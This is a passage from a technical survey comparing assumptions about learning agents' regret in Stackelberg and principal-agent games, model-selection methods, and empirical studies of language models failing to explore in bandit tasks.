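All of these rates are very slow. At depth 8, the paper's bound on average regret per round is of order T^(−1/128). Even ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound falls to a tenth only after 10^128 rounds.

The theorem also requires

ln T ≥ D² ln(4BK ln T).

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues consider this natural, since information needs time to travel through a large tree. But the condition is demanding even for small trees. Thirteen players with two actions each, in a tree with three layers and three children per parent, would need about 7 × 10^28 rounds. If the tree were instead one parent with twelve children, they would still need about 9 × 10^13 rounds.

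The paper's simulation with 13 players can therefore show whether the players' choices move towards the joint optimum, but it can't confirm the theorem at horizons where the theorem applies. The exponents would also be hard to estimate from it. At depth 3, regret bounds with exponents of 7/8 and 11/12 differ by a factor of only about 1.8 after a million rounds, and a change in the constants could easily hide that difference. Testing the tail would take many runs, because a ζ of 1/3 allows the bound to fail in only 1% of runs at that horizon.

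## Stronger and weaker assumptions about a learning follower

BELGIC works because the principal can pay more than the minimum, which leaves the agent worse off each time it refuses. Many players face another learner but can't make such payments. For example, a film site chooses which titles to recommend, and a user who is still discovering their own tastes picks one of them. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated games of this kind in which both players are bandit learners and each sees only its own rewards.

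A leader who can't pay the follower has to take the follower's gaps as they are. If a gap is tiny, the follower can play a suboptimal response for the whole game and still have little regret, so the leader may learn almost nothing from a window bound.

### A limit on the error in every round

Donahue and colleagues therefore use a stronger assumption, which we call a per-round bound. Let n be the number of times the leader has played action a so far. In every round in which the leader plays a, the follower's reward must be at most g(n) below what its best response to a would give. For each leader action, the probability that this fails in any round is at most T^(−3), whatever algorithm the leader uses. With ten leader actions and a million rounds, the total failure probability is at most 1 in 10^17.

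Their anytime bound instead limits the follower's total loss. At all times and with the same probability, the follower's losses over all rounds in which the leader played a sum to at most h(n).

Adding up per-round limits gives an anytime bound. If the follower has M actions and the limit in round n is g(n) = √(M ln T / n), the limits over the first n rounds sum to at most 2√(Mn ln T). An anytime bound does not imply per-round limits, because a bound of order √n allows an occasional large error arbitrarily late in the game.

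Arm elimination, a version of successive elimination that drops actions only at the end of a phase, meets the per-round bound if the follower runs a separate copy for each leader action. Each phase is about four times as long as the one before. With high probability, the remaining actions have gaps of at most a constant multiple of √(M ln T / n). The follower never returns to an action it has dropped, so its largest possible error keeps shrinking.

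Ordinary UCB does return to the poor action, because the good action's bonus shrinks with every pull until the poor action's index is the highest again. With two actions, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and the bonus √(2 ln T / n), UCB still pulls the poor action about 470 times in the last 900,000 rounds, ignoring noise. Each of these pulls adds 0.1 to regret, even though √(M ln T / n) is already below 0.017. Together they add only 47, which hardly matters for an anytime bound. Donahue and colleagues prove that UCB meets the anytime bound and expect, without a proof, that it doesn't meet the per-round one.

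However, the constants for arm elimination are large. Donahue and colleagues let the follower drop an action only if its average is at least 20√(ln T / m) too low after m tries in a phase. With two actions and a gap of 0.1, the follower would still be using both after a million rounds.

At the other extreme, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, need only a bound on expected regret over the whole game. From strongest to weakest, the assumptions are roughly:

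| What the leader assumes about the follower | A learner that qualifies | What the leader can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Small error in every round, with high probability | Arm elimination | Regret of order T^(2/3) against a benchmark that tolerates errors |
| Small regret in every window, with high probability | UCB with a large bonus | Regret of order T^(3/4), using payments |
| Small total regret at all times, with high probability | UCB | Regret of order √T, if errors that are small for one player are small for the other |
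| Small expected regret over the whole game | EXP3 | A total loss of order T^(3/4), if the leader knows the payoffs |

The rates omit logarithmic factors and apply when the follower's own regret is of order √T. They come from different games and benchmarks, so a smaller power of T doesn't mean that the leader is better off.

### How a small error becomes a large loss

Donahue and colleagues show why the leader needs a benchmark that tolerates errors with two games that differ in a single number. In each cell, the leader's mean reward comes first and the follower's second:

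| | b₁ | b₂ in game 1 | b₂ in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6, δ | 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 2δ |
| a₂ | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Let δ = 0.001 and T = 10,000. In game 1, the follower's best response to a₁ is b₁, so the leader should play a₁ and earn 0.6. If the follower plays b₂ instead, it loses only 0.001, but the leader loses 0.4. The follower could make this mistake in every round with a total regret of 10, while the leader would lose 4,000.

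In game 2, the best response to a₁ is b₂. The leader should therefore play a₂, which gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6.

The players can't tell which game they are in, because the follower's mean reward for a₁ and b₂ differs by only 0.002 between the two games. The rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1, so even after 10,000 trials of a₁ and b₂, the players could estimate that mean only to within about 0.01. They will therefore behave almost identically in both games. Suppose they play a₁ in a share p of rounds. The leader then loses at least 0.1(1 − p) per round in game 1, and the follower loses about 0.6p per round in game 2. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = 1/7, where both are about 0.086.

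For longer games, a δ of order 1/√T keeps the two games just as hard to tell apart, so at least one player has linear regret in one of them. A stronger assumption about the follower can't prevent this, because the argument applies even to a single learner that controls both players and sees both rewards.

### Tolerating errors in the benchmark

The benchmark so far was what each player earns if the follower responds perfectly. Donahue and colleagues replace it with one that allows for mistakes. A response is ε-optimal if it costs the follower at most ε. The leader's new benchmark is

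the smallest value, over all ε up to a limit γ, of (the most the leader can guarantee against ε-optimal responses) + ε.

The added ε penalizes the benchmark for tolerating larger errors. The follower's benchmark is similar. It assumes that the leader picks the worst action for the follower among those that might be nearly optimal for the leader, given such errors.

With δ = 0.001 and γ at least that large, the benchmarks become:

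| | Perfect responses: leader, follower | Tolerant: leader, follower |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.6, 0.001 | 0.501, 0.001 |
| Game 2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.003 |

If the leader always plays a₂ and the follower responds with b₁, neither player now loses more than 0.001 per round in either game. But the follower's benchmark in game 2 has fallen from 0.6 to 0.003, so a pair of algorithms could have no regret against this benchmark and still leave the follower with almost nothing. That seems a serious drawback, even though both players can reach the benchmark.

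### Waiting for the follower to learn

Even against the tolerant benchmark, standard algorithms can fail together. Take another of the paper's games:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| a₂ | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

Both players earn the most when the leader plays a₁ and the follower plays b₁. Suppose both use explore-then-commit and the leader finishes exploring first. While the leader explores, the follower alternates between b₁ and b₂, so the leader observes average rewards of about 0.4 for a₁ and 0.45 for a₂ and commits to a₂. The follower later learns to play b₁, but each player still earns 0.1 less per round than it would if the leader played a₁. The tolerant benchmarks in this game are 0.6 and 0.4, so both players have linear regret.

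The leader can avoid this problem by first playing each action often enough for the follower to learn a good response. It discards the rewards from this period and then starts learning with UCB. In the example, it would then see averages of about 0.6 and 0.5.

Suppose the leader waits for W rounds, divided equally among its K actions. Under the per-round bound, the follower's later errors are at most of order ε = √(KM ln T / W). Waiting costs at most W. Afterwards, each player falls short of its benchmark by about ε per round, because the benchmark is at most what the player can get despite such errors, plus ε. Setting W = εT gives a total regret of order

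(KM ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For two actions each and a million rounds, W is about 38,000, or 3.8% of the game.

An anytime bound would not be enough here. After 19,000 rounds with each leader action, a bound of √(Mn ln T) allows the follower a regret of about 720. The follower could respond to a₁ with b₂ the next 300 times and add only 120 to its regret. A leader that has just discarded its data and uses the bonus √(2 ln T / n) would then see a reward of 0.2 from a₁ and 0.5 from a₂. It would play a₁ only about 300 times in the remaining rounds and lose nearly 100,000. Donahue and colleagues use a bonus about seven times as large, which would prevent this at a million rounds. But even that bonus would fail for large enough T, because the regret that an anytime bound allows by the end of the waiting period grows roughly like T^(1/3), while the number of bad responses needed to mislead the leader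 grows only like ln T.

No pair of algorithms can improve on T^(2/3) regret in general. In the lower-bound example, a₂ gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 3δ whatever the follower does, while a₁ and b₁ give them 0.5 + δ and δ. With a₁ and b₂, the leader gets nothing and the follower gets either 0 or 2δ. The players need about 1/δ² trials of this pair to find out which, and the leader loses about 0.5 in each trial. If they don't find out, they lose about δ per round in one of the two cases. With δ = T^(−1/3), both losses are of order T^(2/3). The players need a precise estimate of a pair that gives the leader nothing, whereas a learner in an ordinary bandit problem needs only a rough estimate of a clearly bad arm.

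The anytime bound is enough if the players agree on which outcomes differ substantially. Donahue and colleagues assume that the difference between two outcomes for one player is at most L times the difference for the other. An error that lowers the follower's reward by x then lowers the leader's by at most Lx. The leader can start learning immediately if it enlarges its bonus in proportion to L. Even against the original benchmark, the leader's regret is of order L√(KMT ln T) and the follower's is at most L times larger. In game 1, however, L is at least 0.4/0.001 = 400, which makes these bounds useless at realistic horizons.

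### When expected regret is enough

Lin and Chen consider a principal who knows the payoffs and uses the same strategy x in every round. They assume that the agent's expected regret is at most CReg(T) compared with the best fixed rule for responding to the principal's signals. The principal needs to know this bound, but not which algorithm the agent uses.

To see why they don't need a tail bound, leave out the signals and let ρ(a) be the expected share of rounds in which the agent takes action a. If u and v are the principal's and the agent's mean rewards, then

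principal's expected total = T × sum of ρ(a) u(x, a),

agent's expected regret = T × sum of ρ(a) [best v(x, ·) − v(x, a)].

Both expressions are linear in ρ, so the principal's expected reward doesn't depend on when the agent makes its mistakes or whether they all fall in the same run. An agent that refuses 5% of offers in every run gives the principal the same expected reward as one that refuses every offer in 5% of runs.

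For example, suppose the fishery knows that 0.1 is the smallest payment that will secure clean water and always offers 0.12. If the factory's expected regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, it refuses at most 50,000 times on average, since each refusal costs it 0.02. The fishery earns 0.58 when the factory accepts and 0.2 when it refuses. It therefore falls short of the ideal 0.6 by at most 0.039 per round on average.

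A larger margin makes refusals rarer but costs more in every other round. The best margin is proportional to the square root of the agent's average regret, which gives Lin and Chen's bound:

principal's average reward ≥ U* − O(√(CReg(T)/T)),

where U* is what the principal could earn from a perfectly responding agent. They prove that the square root is unavoidable in general. If CReg(T) is of order √T, the total loss is of order T^(3/4), the same as BELGIC's.

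The bound requires that the principal can make any of the agent's actions best by some margin G. In Stackelberg games the loss is proportional to 1/√G, so it is large if the leader can create only tiny margins. The principal must also know in advance which strategy to use. BELGIC's principal has to infer it from the agent's choices, and one unlucky batch can then affect every later payment. The principal's loss is no longer linear in the agent's average play, so the timing of mistakes matters again.

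### Agents who may know more than the principal

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops the assumption that payoffs come from fixed distributions. In its main example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator then approves or rejects the drug. The company wants every drug approved, but the regulator wants to approve only good ones. If both know that a third of drugs are good, the company's best trial recommends approval for all the good drugs and half of the bad ones. An "approve" recommendation is then right half the time, which is just enough for the regulator to follow it, so two thirds of all drugs are approved. In the repeated game, good and bad drugs can arrive in any order, and the company has to do nearly as well as it would with the best fixed trial.

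The regulator's low regret is not enough for this. Camara and colleagues prove that whatever strategy the company uses, there are a regulator with vanishing average regret and a sequence of drugs that keep the company's average regret from vanishing. Such a regulator behaves as if it knew something about the next drug that the company doesn't, and uses this knowledge under some trials but not others. The knowledge lets it do better than low regret requires, so it can ignore the knowledge under some trials and still have low regret.

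They therefore require low counterfactual internal regret. Roughly, the agent must make full use of any information that its behaviour would reveal under any of the principal's alternative policies. They also assume that if the agent's errors are at most ε, the principal's best and worst cases differ by at most a multiple of ε. Game 1 violates this second assumption, because an error of 0.001 lowers what the leader can guarantee from 0.6 to 0.5.

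Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, state the conditions differently:

- The agent has low expected swap regret, so it couldn't gain much by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it used it. This must hold in the actual game and also in the games that would have followed if the principal had used any one fixed policy throughout.
- Given the principal's policy and recommendation, the agent's actions are nearly uncorrelated with the unknown state, such as the quality of the drug. They call this "no secret information" and prove that the first condition alone is insufficient.

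Collina and colleagues use stable policies to avoid assuming that errors matter about equally to both players. Under a stable policy, every response other than the best is either much worse for the agent or about as good for the principal as the best response. In game 1, a₂ is stable because a mistake lowers the follower's payoff by 0.2, but a₁ is not. Collina and colleagues construct nearly optimal stable policies for contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of revenue and for persuasion problems with two states. They also show that some games have no such policies.

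Neither paper needs a tail bound, but their assumptions still aren't weak, because both restrict how the agent would behave under policies the principal never used. A bound on regret in the actual game doesn't restrict this.

### Specifying the agent's behaviour

One can also describe how the agent chooses instead of limiting its regret. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, assume that after an initial period, the probability that the agent misses its truly best arm in round t, with payments included, is at most

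k√(ln(2t)/t)

for some constant k. With k = 1, this is 3.1% in round 10,000 and 0.4% in round 1,000,000.

This can't be true for every offer. If a payment makes two arms almost equally good, an agent that has only estimated their means will often pick the wrong one, and BELGIC's binary search produces such offers by design. In Dogan and colleagues' work, the principal explores with random payments, which rarely create near-ties, and then looks for the mean rewards that best explain the agent's choices.

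Liu and Ratliff make the more realistic assumption that the agent picks the arm with the highest observed average plus payment. With a probability that shrinks at the same rate, the agent may explore any other arm instead. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the principal's regret bounds are:

| Agent | Principal's regret | Power of T at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the truly best arm, bound by Dogan and colleagues | T^(11/12) | 316,000 |
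| The same agent, bound by Liu and Ratliff | √T | 1,000 |
| Always follows its observed averages | √T | 1,000 |
| Follows its averages but sometimes explores | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

Liu and Ratliff point out that Scheid and colleagues' window assumption excludes agents that always choose the option with the highest average reward so far. On the news site, such an agent might show each headline once and get a click only on the second, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The first headline's average is then 0 and the second's stays above 0, so without payments the agent never shows the first headline again, even though it is the better one. The agent's expected regret therefore grows linearly, which also violates every other regret bound in this section.

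A principal can still do well against this agent by paying it to try the neglected headline again. The principal also learns from each refusal that the payment was smaller than the difference between two averages. An agent that is bad at its own problem can therefore be easier to deal with than one with low regret, as long as the principal knows the agent's rule.

### Leaders who react to the follower

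Regret compares what the follower earned with what it could have earned against the leader's actual actions. But if the leader reacts to the follower, different behaviour by the follower would have changed those actions. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing what the follower earned with what it would have earned if it had behaved differently from the start. A factory that accepts every good offer from BELGIC has no ordinary regret, but it may have large policy regret, because refusing early would have brought higher payments later.

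Camara and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Arora, Dekel and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent that reacts. Camara and colleagues avoid the problem by having the principal ignore the agent's past responses, which makes the agent's two kinds of regret coincide. BELGIC can't ignore those responses because it learns from them.

A leader can also exploit a follower that has almost no ordinary regret. In an example by Lin and Chen, a sender sees whether the state is A or B, each with probability 1/2, and sends signal 1 or 2. The receiver then chooses between three actions:

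| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's payoff in state A | slightly above 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Receiver's payoff in state B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sender's payoff in state A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Sender's payoff in state B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The receiver's algorithm is mean-based, so after each signal it nearly always picks the action with the highest total past payoff for that signal. EXP3 is one such algorithm. In the first half of the game, signal 1 means A and signal 2 means B, so the receiver learns to answer 1 with L and 2 with M. Then the sender swaps the signals. After signal 1, L's total soon falls below R's, and M's is still lower because of its old losses, so the receiver picks R in state B and the sender earns 2. After signal 2, M still has the highest total almost until the end because of its old gains.

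The sender earns about 1/2 per round on average, while the best fixed strategy against a perfectly responding receiver earns 0. (The paper's table gives the sender −2 for M in state A, which would cancel the gain, but the proof uses 0.) Low swap regret limits this gain, because Lin and Chen prove that a principal can earn at most U* plus a multiple of the agent's average swap regret.

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, construct a similar attack on a UCB follower. Their leader knows both players' payoffs and sees the follower's pull counts and average rewards, while the follower sees only its own actions and rewards. The leader first makes a target action very rewarding for the follower. It then switches to a strategy under which this action is good for the leader but no longer the follower's best. The follower keeps choosing the target until that action's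 average reward has fallen far enough for UCB to choose another.

In the main test, the target first gives the follower 1 per round and the leader nothing. After the switch, it gives the leader 1 and the follower 0.45, while the follower's other action would give the follower 0.55. After 1,000 rewards of 1, the follower stays with the target for about 3,500 more rounds and loses about 350. If its payoffs had been fixed at 0.45 and 0.55 from the start, it would have chosen the worse action only about 30 times by then and lost about 3. UCB's usual regret bound doesn't cover this game because the leader changes the mean rewards.

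A follower that saw the leader's actions and kept separate averages for each would not have been misled this way. This is how the followers in Donahue and colleagues' work can have regret bounds that hold against any leader. UCB agents facing BELGIC are similarly protected because they see the payments and leave them out of their averages.

The attack is less profitable than it looks. Kocabay and colleagues prove that the leader gains if

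(rounds in the trap) × (extra reward per round) > (rounds of preparation) × (loss per round).

An honest leader in the test game can mix its two strategies so that the target is just barely the follower's best action, and earn 10/11 per round. The trap therefore earns an extra 1/11 per round for about 3,500 rounds, or about 320 in total. The leader loses about 910 while preparing the trap, so the condition fails.

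In the simulation, the deceptive leader still earned about 150,200 over 200,000 rounds, compared with 95,000 for an honest one. The honest leader earned less because its mix left the follower exactly indifferent, so the follower chose the target only about half the time. A mix slightly more favorable to the follower would give the follower a gap of 0.032 and the leader 0.88 per round. UCB would then choose the other action fewer than 500 times, and the leader would earn about 175,000 without deception.

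Kocabay and colleagues also note that the gain would be linear in T if a short preparation of order √(T ln T) rounds led to a trap that lasted for a fixed fraction of the T rounds. In a fixed game, the trap can't keep filling that fraction as T grows. During the trap, the target's average falls towards its low value while the neglected action's bonus keeps rising, so UCB eventually selects that action again.

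Their other simulations gave mixed results. In random games with ten actions per player, the deceptive leader earned about 2,100 on average and the honest one 9,900. When the follower in the main test reset its averages after a sudden drop in rewards, it escaped after three rounds, and the leader earned about 500 less than it would have by being honest.

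## Checking another learner's regret bound from its behaviour

A principal that assumes a tail bound could try to check it by watching the agent. With a tail exponent of ζ = 2 and T = 10,000, the bound may fail in one run out of 100 million. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. Supporting this bound at 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 million runs without a failure.

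| Tail exponent ζ | Permitted failure probability at T = 10,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4.6% | 64 |
| 1/2 | 1% | 300 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 300 million |

Refuting a bound is much easier than confirming one. If the bound with ζ = 2 were true, the probability of any failure in 300 runs would be at most 3 in a million, so a single failure is strong evidence against it.

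But the check is also useful only if the learner could fail it. For Scheid and colleagues' UCB agent with two arms, the regret threshold at 10,000 rounds is about 6,000. A news site that always shows the worse headline has a regret of only 1,000, so any algorithm would stay below the threshold on that problem. Only gaps above 0.6 could produce a failure. Shorter windows don't help much, because the bound is trivial below about 3,600 rounds, and at that length the permitted failure probability is only 1 in 13 million.

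In practice, a bound this strong has to come from knowing the algorithm. A computer could simulate 300 million runs of UCB, but only with the agent's code, and someone who has the code can instead prove the bound for all problems at once. Without the code, the principal has only one run and can't calculate its realised regret.

### Dropping a learner whose rewards contradict its bound

One can still test a bound while relying on it if there are several learners to compare. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) studies a selector that has M learning algorithms and picks one in each round to choose the arm. Only that learner sees the reward and updates. Each learner i has a claimed bound Rᵢ(n) on its realised regret after n uses, and the claim may be false. The selector always uses the learner whose bound is currently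 lowest, which keeps the bounds of all remaining learners nearly equal.

Let Uᵢ be learner i's average reward after nᵢ uses, and let wᵢ be a margin for reward noise. The margins are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they hold for all learners at all times. No learner's choices can earn more than the best mean μ* on average, so every learner j gives a lower limit:

μ* ≥ Uⱼ − wⱼ.

If learner i's claim is true, its choices fall short of μ* by at most Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ per round, which gives an upper limit:

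μ* ≤ Uᵢ + Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ + wᵢ.

When learner i's upper limit is below another learner's lower limit, its claim must be false, and the selector drops it.

Suppose the news site uses two learners that both claim a regret of at most 2√n. The first had an unlucky start and only ever shows the second headline, so it averages 0.5 clicks per visitor. The second averages 0.59. With δ = 0.05 and the constants from the paper's proof, the test gives:

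| Uses of each learner | Noise margin | Upper limit from the stuck learner | Lower limit from the other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.034 | 0.566 | 0.556 | Keep both |
| 8,000 | 0.024 | 0.547 | 0.566 | Drop the stuck learner |

The stuck learner's claim is false after 400 uses, when its regret passes 2√400 = 40. The selector needs about 4,900 uses to detect this, and by then the site has lost 490 clicks.

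If both learners had neglected the first headline, both averages would be about 0.5 and the selector would never drop either learner. The theory therefore assumes that at least one claim is true. This seriously limits the method for a principal with a single agent, because the principal has nothing to compare the agent with. BELGIC's principal also doesn't see the agent's rewards. The method is much better suited to a company choosing between its own algorithms.

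For claims of the form dᵢC√n, where dᵢ differs between learners, the selector's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to logarithms, of order

(M + √B d*) d* C√T.

Here B is the number of learners with false claims, and d* is the value of dᵢ for the best learner with a true claim. That learner's bound is d*C√T. The factor M appears because the selector keeps all the bounds equal, so each learner can incur as much regret as the best one. The other term accounts for the regret from learners with false claims. If their regret is linear, as in the example, the selector drops them early enough that this term hardly grows with T.

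### Why the test needs a bound on realised regret

The upper limit on μ* is valid only if Rᵢ bounds the learner's regret in the run the selector observes. The erratic learner from earlier has an average regret of 100, but its regret is 1,050 in bad runs. In a bad run, the test could drop it for violating a bound of 100, even though that bound holds in expectation. The selector's guarantee compares it with the best learner whose claimed bound is true, and it would have dropped that learner.

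Markov's inequality can turn an expectation bound into a high-probability bound, but the selector would have to multiply the bound by 20 to be 95% sure of it at a given n. In the news site example, the claim would become 40√n, and the selector would need about 244,000 uses to drop the stuck learner instead of 4,900. This still isn't quite enough, because the 95% guarantee applies to one value of n at a time and the test requires the bound to hold at every n at once.

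Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2023), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, describe a selector that doesn't need learners to claim a regret bound. It gives each learner a small coefficient d and treats d√n as the learner's regret bound after it has played n rounds. When a learner fails the test, the selector doubles its d instead of dropping it, so the learner gets fewer rounds from then on. The selector's regret depends on the smallest coefficient that any learner achieves in that run, which can be much lower than that learner's average across runs.

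In their first example, two UCB learners with different exploration bonuses play five Gaussian arms. As with UCB(δ), a learner can permanently neglect the best arm, so runs of the same learner differ widely. The selector has lower expected regret than either learner because it needs only one of them to have a good run.

This also works with copies of a single algorithm. If each copy independently gets stuck in 5% of runs, three copies all get stuck in only 1 run out of 8,000. In a test over 100 repetitions, the doubling selector had an average regret of 431, compared with 574 for a selector that ran UCB with the copies as arms. But the reported error margins imply standard deviations of about 910 for the doubling selector and 170 for the UCB selector, so the difference in averages could easily be chance, and someone with only one run might prefer the UCB selector. UCB has no guarantee in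 this role, however, and it did much worse than the doubling selector on the four linear bandit tasks.

Later work still relies on tail assumptions. The proof in *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) uses the condition that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best learner's regret stays below d*√t at all times.

### Corralling with expected regret

In *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) work with expected regret instead. Their selector, CORRAL, picks a learner at random in each round and never drops one. It can't rely on expected regret alone, because a learner may behave quite differently when it receives only some of the rounds. They construct a pair of learners, one of which has constant regret when it runs by itself, and prove that every selector using this pair has linear expected regret.

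CORRAL's analysis therefore also assumes that each learner is stable. CORRAL divides the loss a learner sees by p, the probability of picking that learner, as EXP3 does in its loss estimates, so the loss can be as large as 1/p. A learner is stable if its expected regret grows at most in proportion to (1/p)^α, for the smallest p in the run and some α of at most 1. With a suitable learning rate, CORRAL's expected regret is then of order √(MT) + M R(T), up to logarithms, where R(T) is the learner's own bound. Setting this learning rate requires knowing R(T).

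Many standard algorithms are stable, or become stable after small changes. But CORRAL doesn't test stability while it runs, so a false assumption could go unnoticed. Pacchiano and colleagues describe a later variant that replaces the stability assumption with a high-probability regret bound. In their 2023 experiments, CORRAL had higher average regret than both of their selectors on all six tasks.

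### Inferring what an agent wants from its low regret

Economists instead assume that an agent's regret is small and work out which preferences would make this true. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) applies this to advertisers who bid for clicks next to search results. The data show each advertiser's bids and how many clicks any other fixed bid would have brought, and at what cost, but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser.

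If the advertiser's average regret per auction is at most ε, no fixed bid could have earned it more than ε extra. For every alternative bid,

v × (extra clicks) ≤ extra cost + ε.

Higher bids give upper limits on v and lower bids give lower limits. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 0.02 more clicks per auction for another 5 cents, while a lower bid would have lost 0.02 clicks and saved 3 cents. With no regret, a click must be worth between $1.50 and $2.50. With a regret of up to 1 cent, the range widens to between $1 and $3. Each cent of regret moves each limit by 50 cents, because the inequality divides ε by the change in clicks.

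An error in the assumed ε can therefore cause a much larger error in v. If a click is really worth $3, the advertiser in this example bids too low and has a regret of 1 cent per auction. A researcher who assumes zero regret would conclude that a click is worth at most $2.50, mistaking poor bidding for a lower value.

The data refute an assumed ε if it is so small that no v satisfies all the inequalities, but they can't confirm that an assumed ε is correct. In the example, the data are consistent with zero regret even though the advertiser's regret is 1 cent.

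Nekipelov and colleagues studied a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often. For each listing, an ad paired with a keyword, they found the value of v that minimized the advertiser's relative regret. This minimum was almost zero for about 30% of listings. For the rest, it was spread roughly evenly up to 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. The true regrets may be higher, so assuming low regret over a single week seems wrong for most of these listings.

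An expectation bound is enough for the average over many similar listings if the alternative bids are fixed, because the limits on v are then linear in ε. For one listing in one week, the researcher needs a bound on realised regret.

### Language models that abandon the best arm

A language model doesn't come with a proven regret bound, so researchers have to observe its choices. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a five-armed bandit. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others did so with probability 0.4. The prompt described the game and listed the results so far. Most experiments lasted 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 runs for each combination of model and prompt.

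A suffix failure is a run in which the learner never chooses the best arm in the second half of the game. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt had suffix failures in 5 of 10 runs. Over 1,000 runs each, the rate was 2% for UCB and 48% for a greedy algorithm that always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. In 20 longer runs of 500 rounds each, GPT-4 chose the best arm only a few times in more than 60% of the runs, so these failures don't go away quickly.

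Someone looking only at rewards would have missed the problem, because GPT-4's median run with the simplest prompt scored 0.63 and UCB's scored 0.55, on a scale where always choosing a bad arm scores 0 on average and always choosing the best arm scores 1. Some of GPT-4's runs settled on the best arm almost immediately, and over 100 rounds they did better than a learner that kept exploring.

The only combination that succeeded was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of each arm's average reward, and an instruction to reason step by step. It had no suffix failures in 10 runs of 100 rounds, and apparently one failure across 40 runs of 200 rounds. When the prompt gave the raw history instead of the table, 12% of the 200-round runs had suffix failures.

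Studies from 2025 and 2026 find the same split between good and bad runs. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had language models choose which of two other agents should do a task, in 30 runs of 50 rounds. UCB mostly chose the better agent. Every language model tested almost always chose the better agent in some runs and almost always chose the worse one in others. Models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds.

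In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), training on bandit problems lowered models' average regret, but the trained models abandoned the best arm more often in games of 300 rounds. Bandit policies tuned for expected regret have a similar trade-off, though their failures are much rarer.

Making the model's output more random doesn't seem to help either. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two-armed bandits and found that they rarely rechecked the arm they had rejected. Raising the sampling temperature changed individual choices but left the underlying strategy much the same.

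Arm names also matter, which they never do for UCB. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave arms names that pointed either towards the best arm or away from it. With three arms, normalised regret after nine turns was:

| Model | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 |

With five arms, Gemini's regret rose from 0.09 to 0.60. A regret bound checked with neutral names may therefore fail when the arms are real products or companies. The models tested were small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

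### What a few dozen runs can show about tails

These experiments can reveal common failures but not rare ones. If a model has no failures in 10 runs, its failure probability could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The limit is 9.5% for 30 runs with no failures and about 11% for 40 runs with one failure. The results for GPT-4's successful prompt therefore support only a small tail exponent ζ. With 10 failure-free runs of 100 rounds, ζ could be as low as 0.29.

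The failures are more informative. In the five-armed game, a suffix failure means at least 50 rounds with a gap of 0.2, so regret is at least 10, which equals √100. Five failures in 10 runs imply a failure probability of at least 22%, which rules out the bound √t at this horizon for any ζ above about 0.33. They cannot rule out the bound 2√t, because it allows a regret of 20, the most a player can lose in 100 rounds of this game.

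Measures of spread are also rare. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the average regret of the worst 30% of runs alongside the overall average. The worst-30% average helps identify an unreliable learner, but a failure in 1% of runs would barely change it.

Cost is the main obstacle to larger samples because every round needs a new query to the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used about 50,000 queries for all their GPT-4 experiments. Testing ζ = 2 at a horizon of only 100 rounds would take 30,000 clean runs, or 3 million queries, for one model with one prompt on one problem. This may be affordable with a cheap model, but the result would not cover longer games or other prompts.

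Running many copies side by side gives less information if they can see each other's choices. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B had more regret when it could copy other players than when it played alone, and its populations quickly narrowed to fewer arms. If 30 copies follow the same early mistake, they are closer to one observation of the tail of the regret distribution than to 30.
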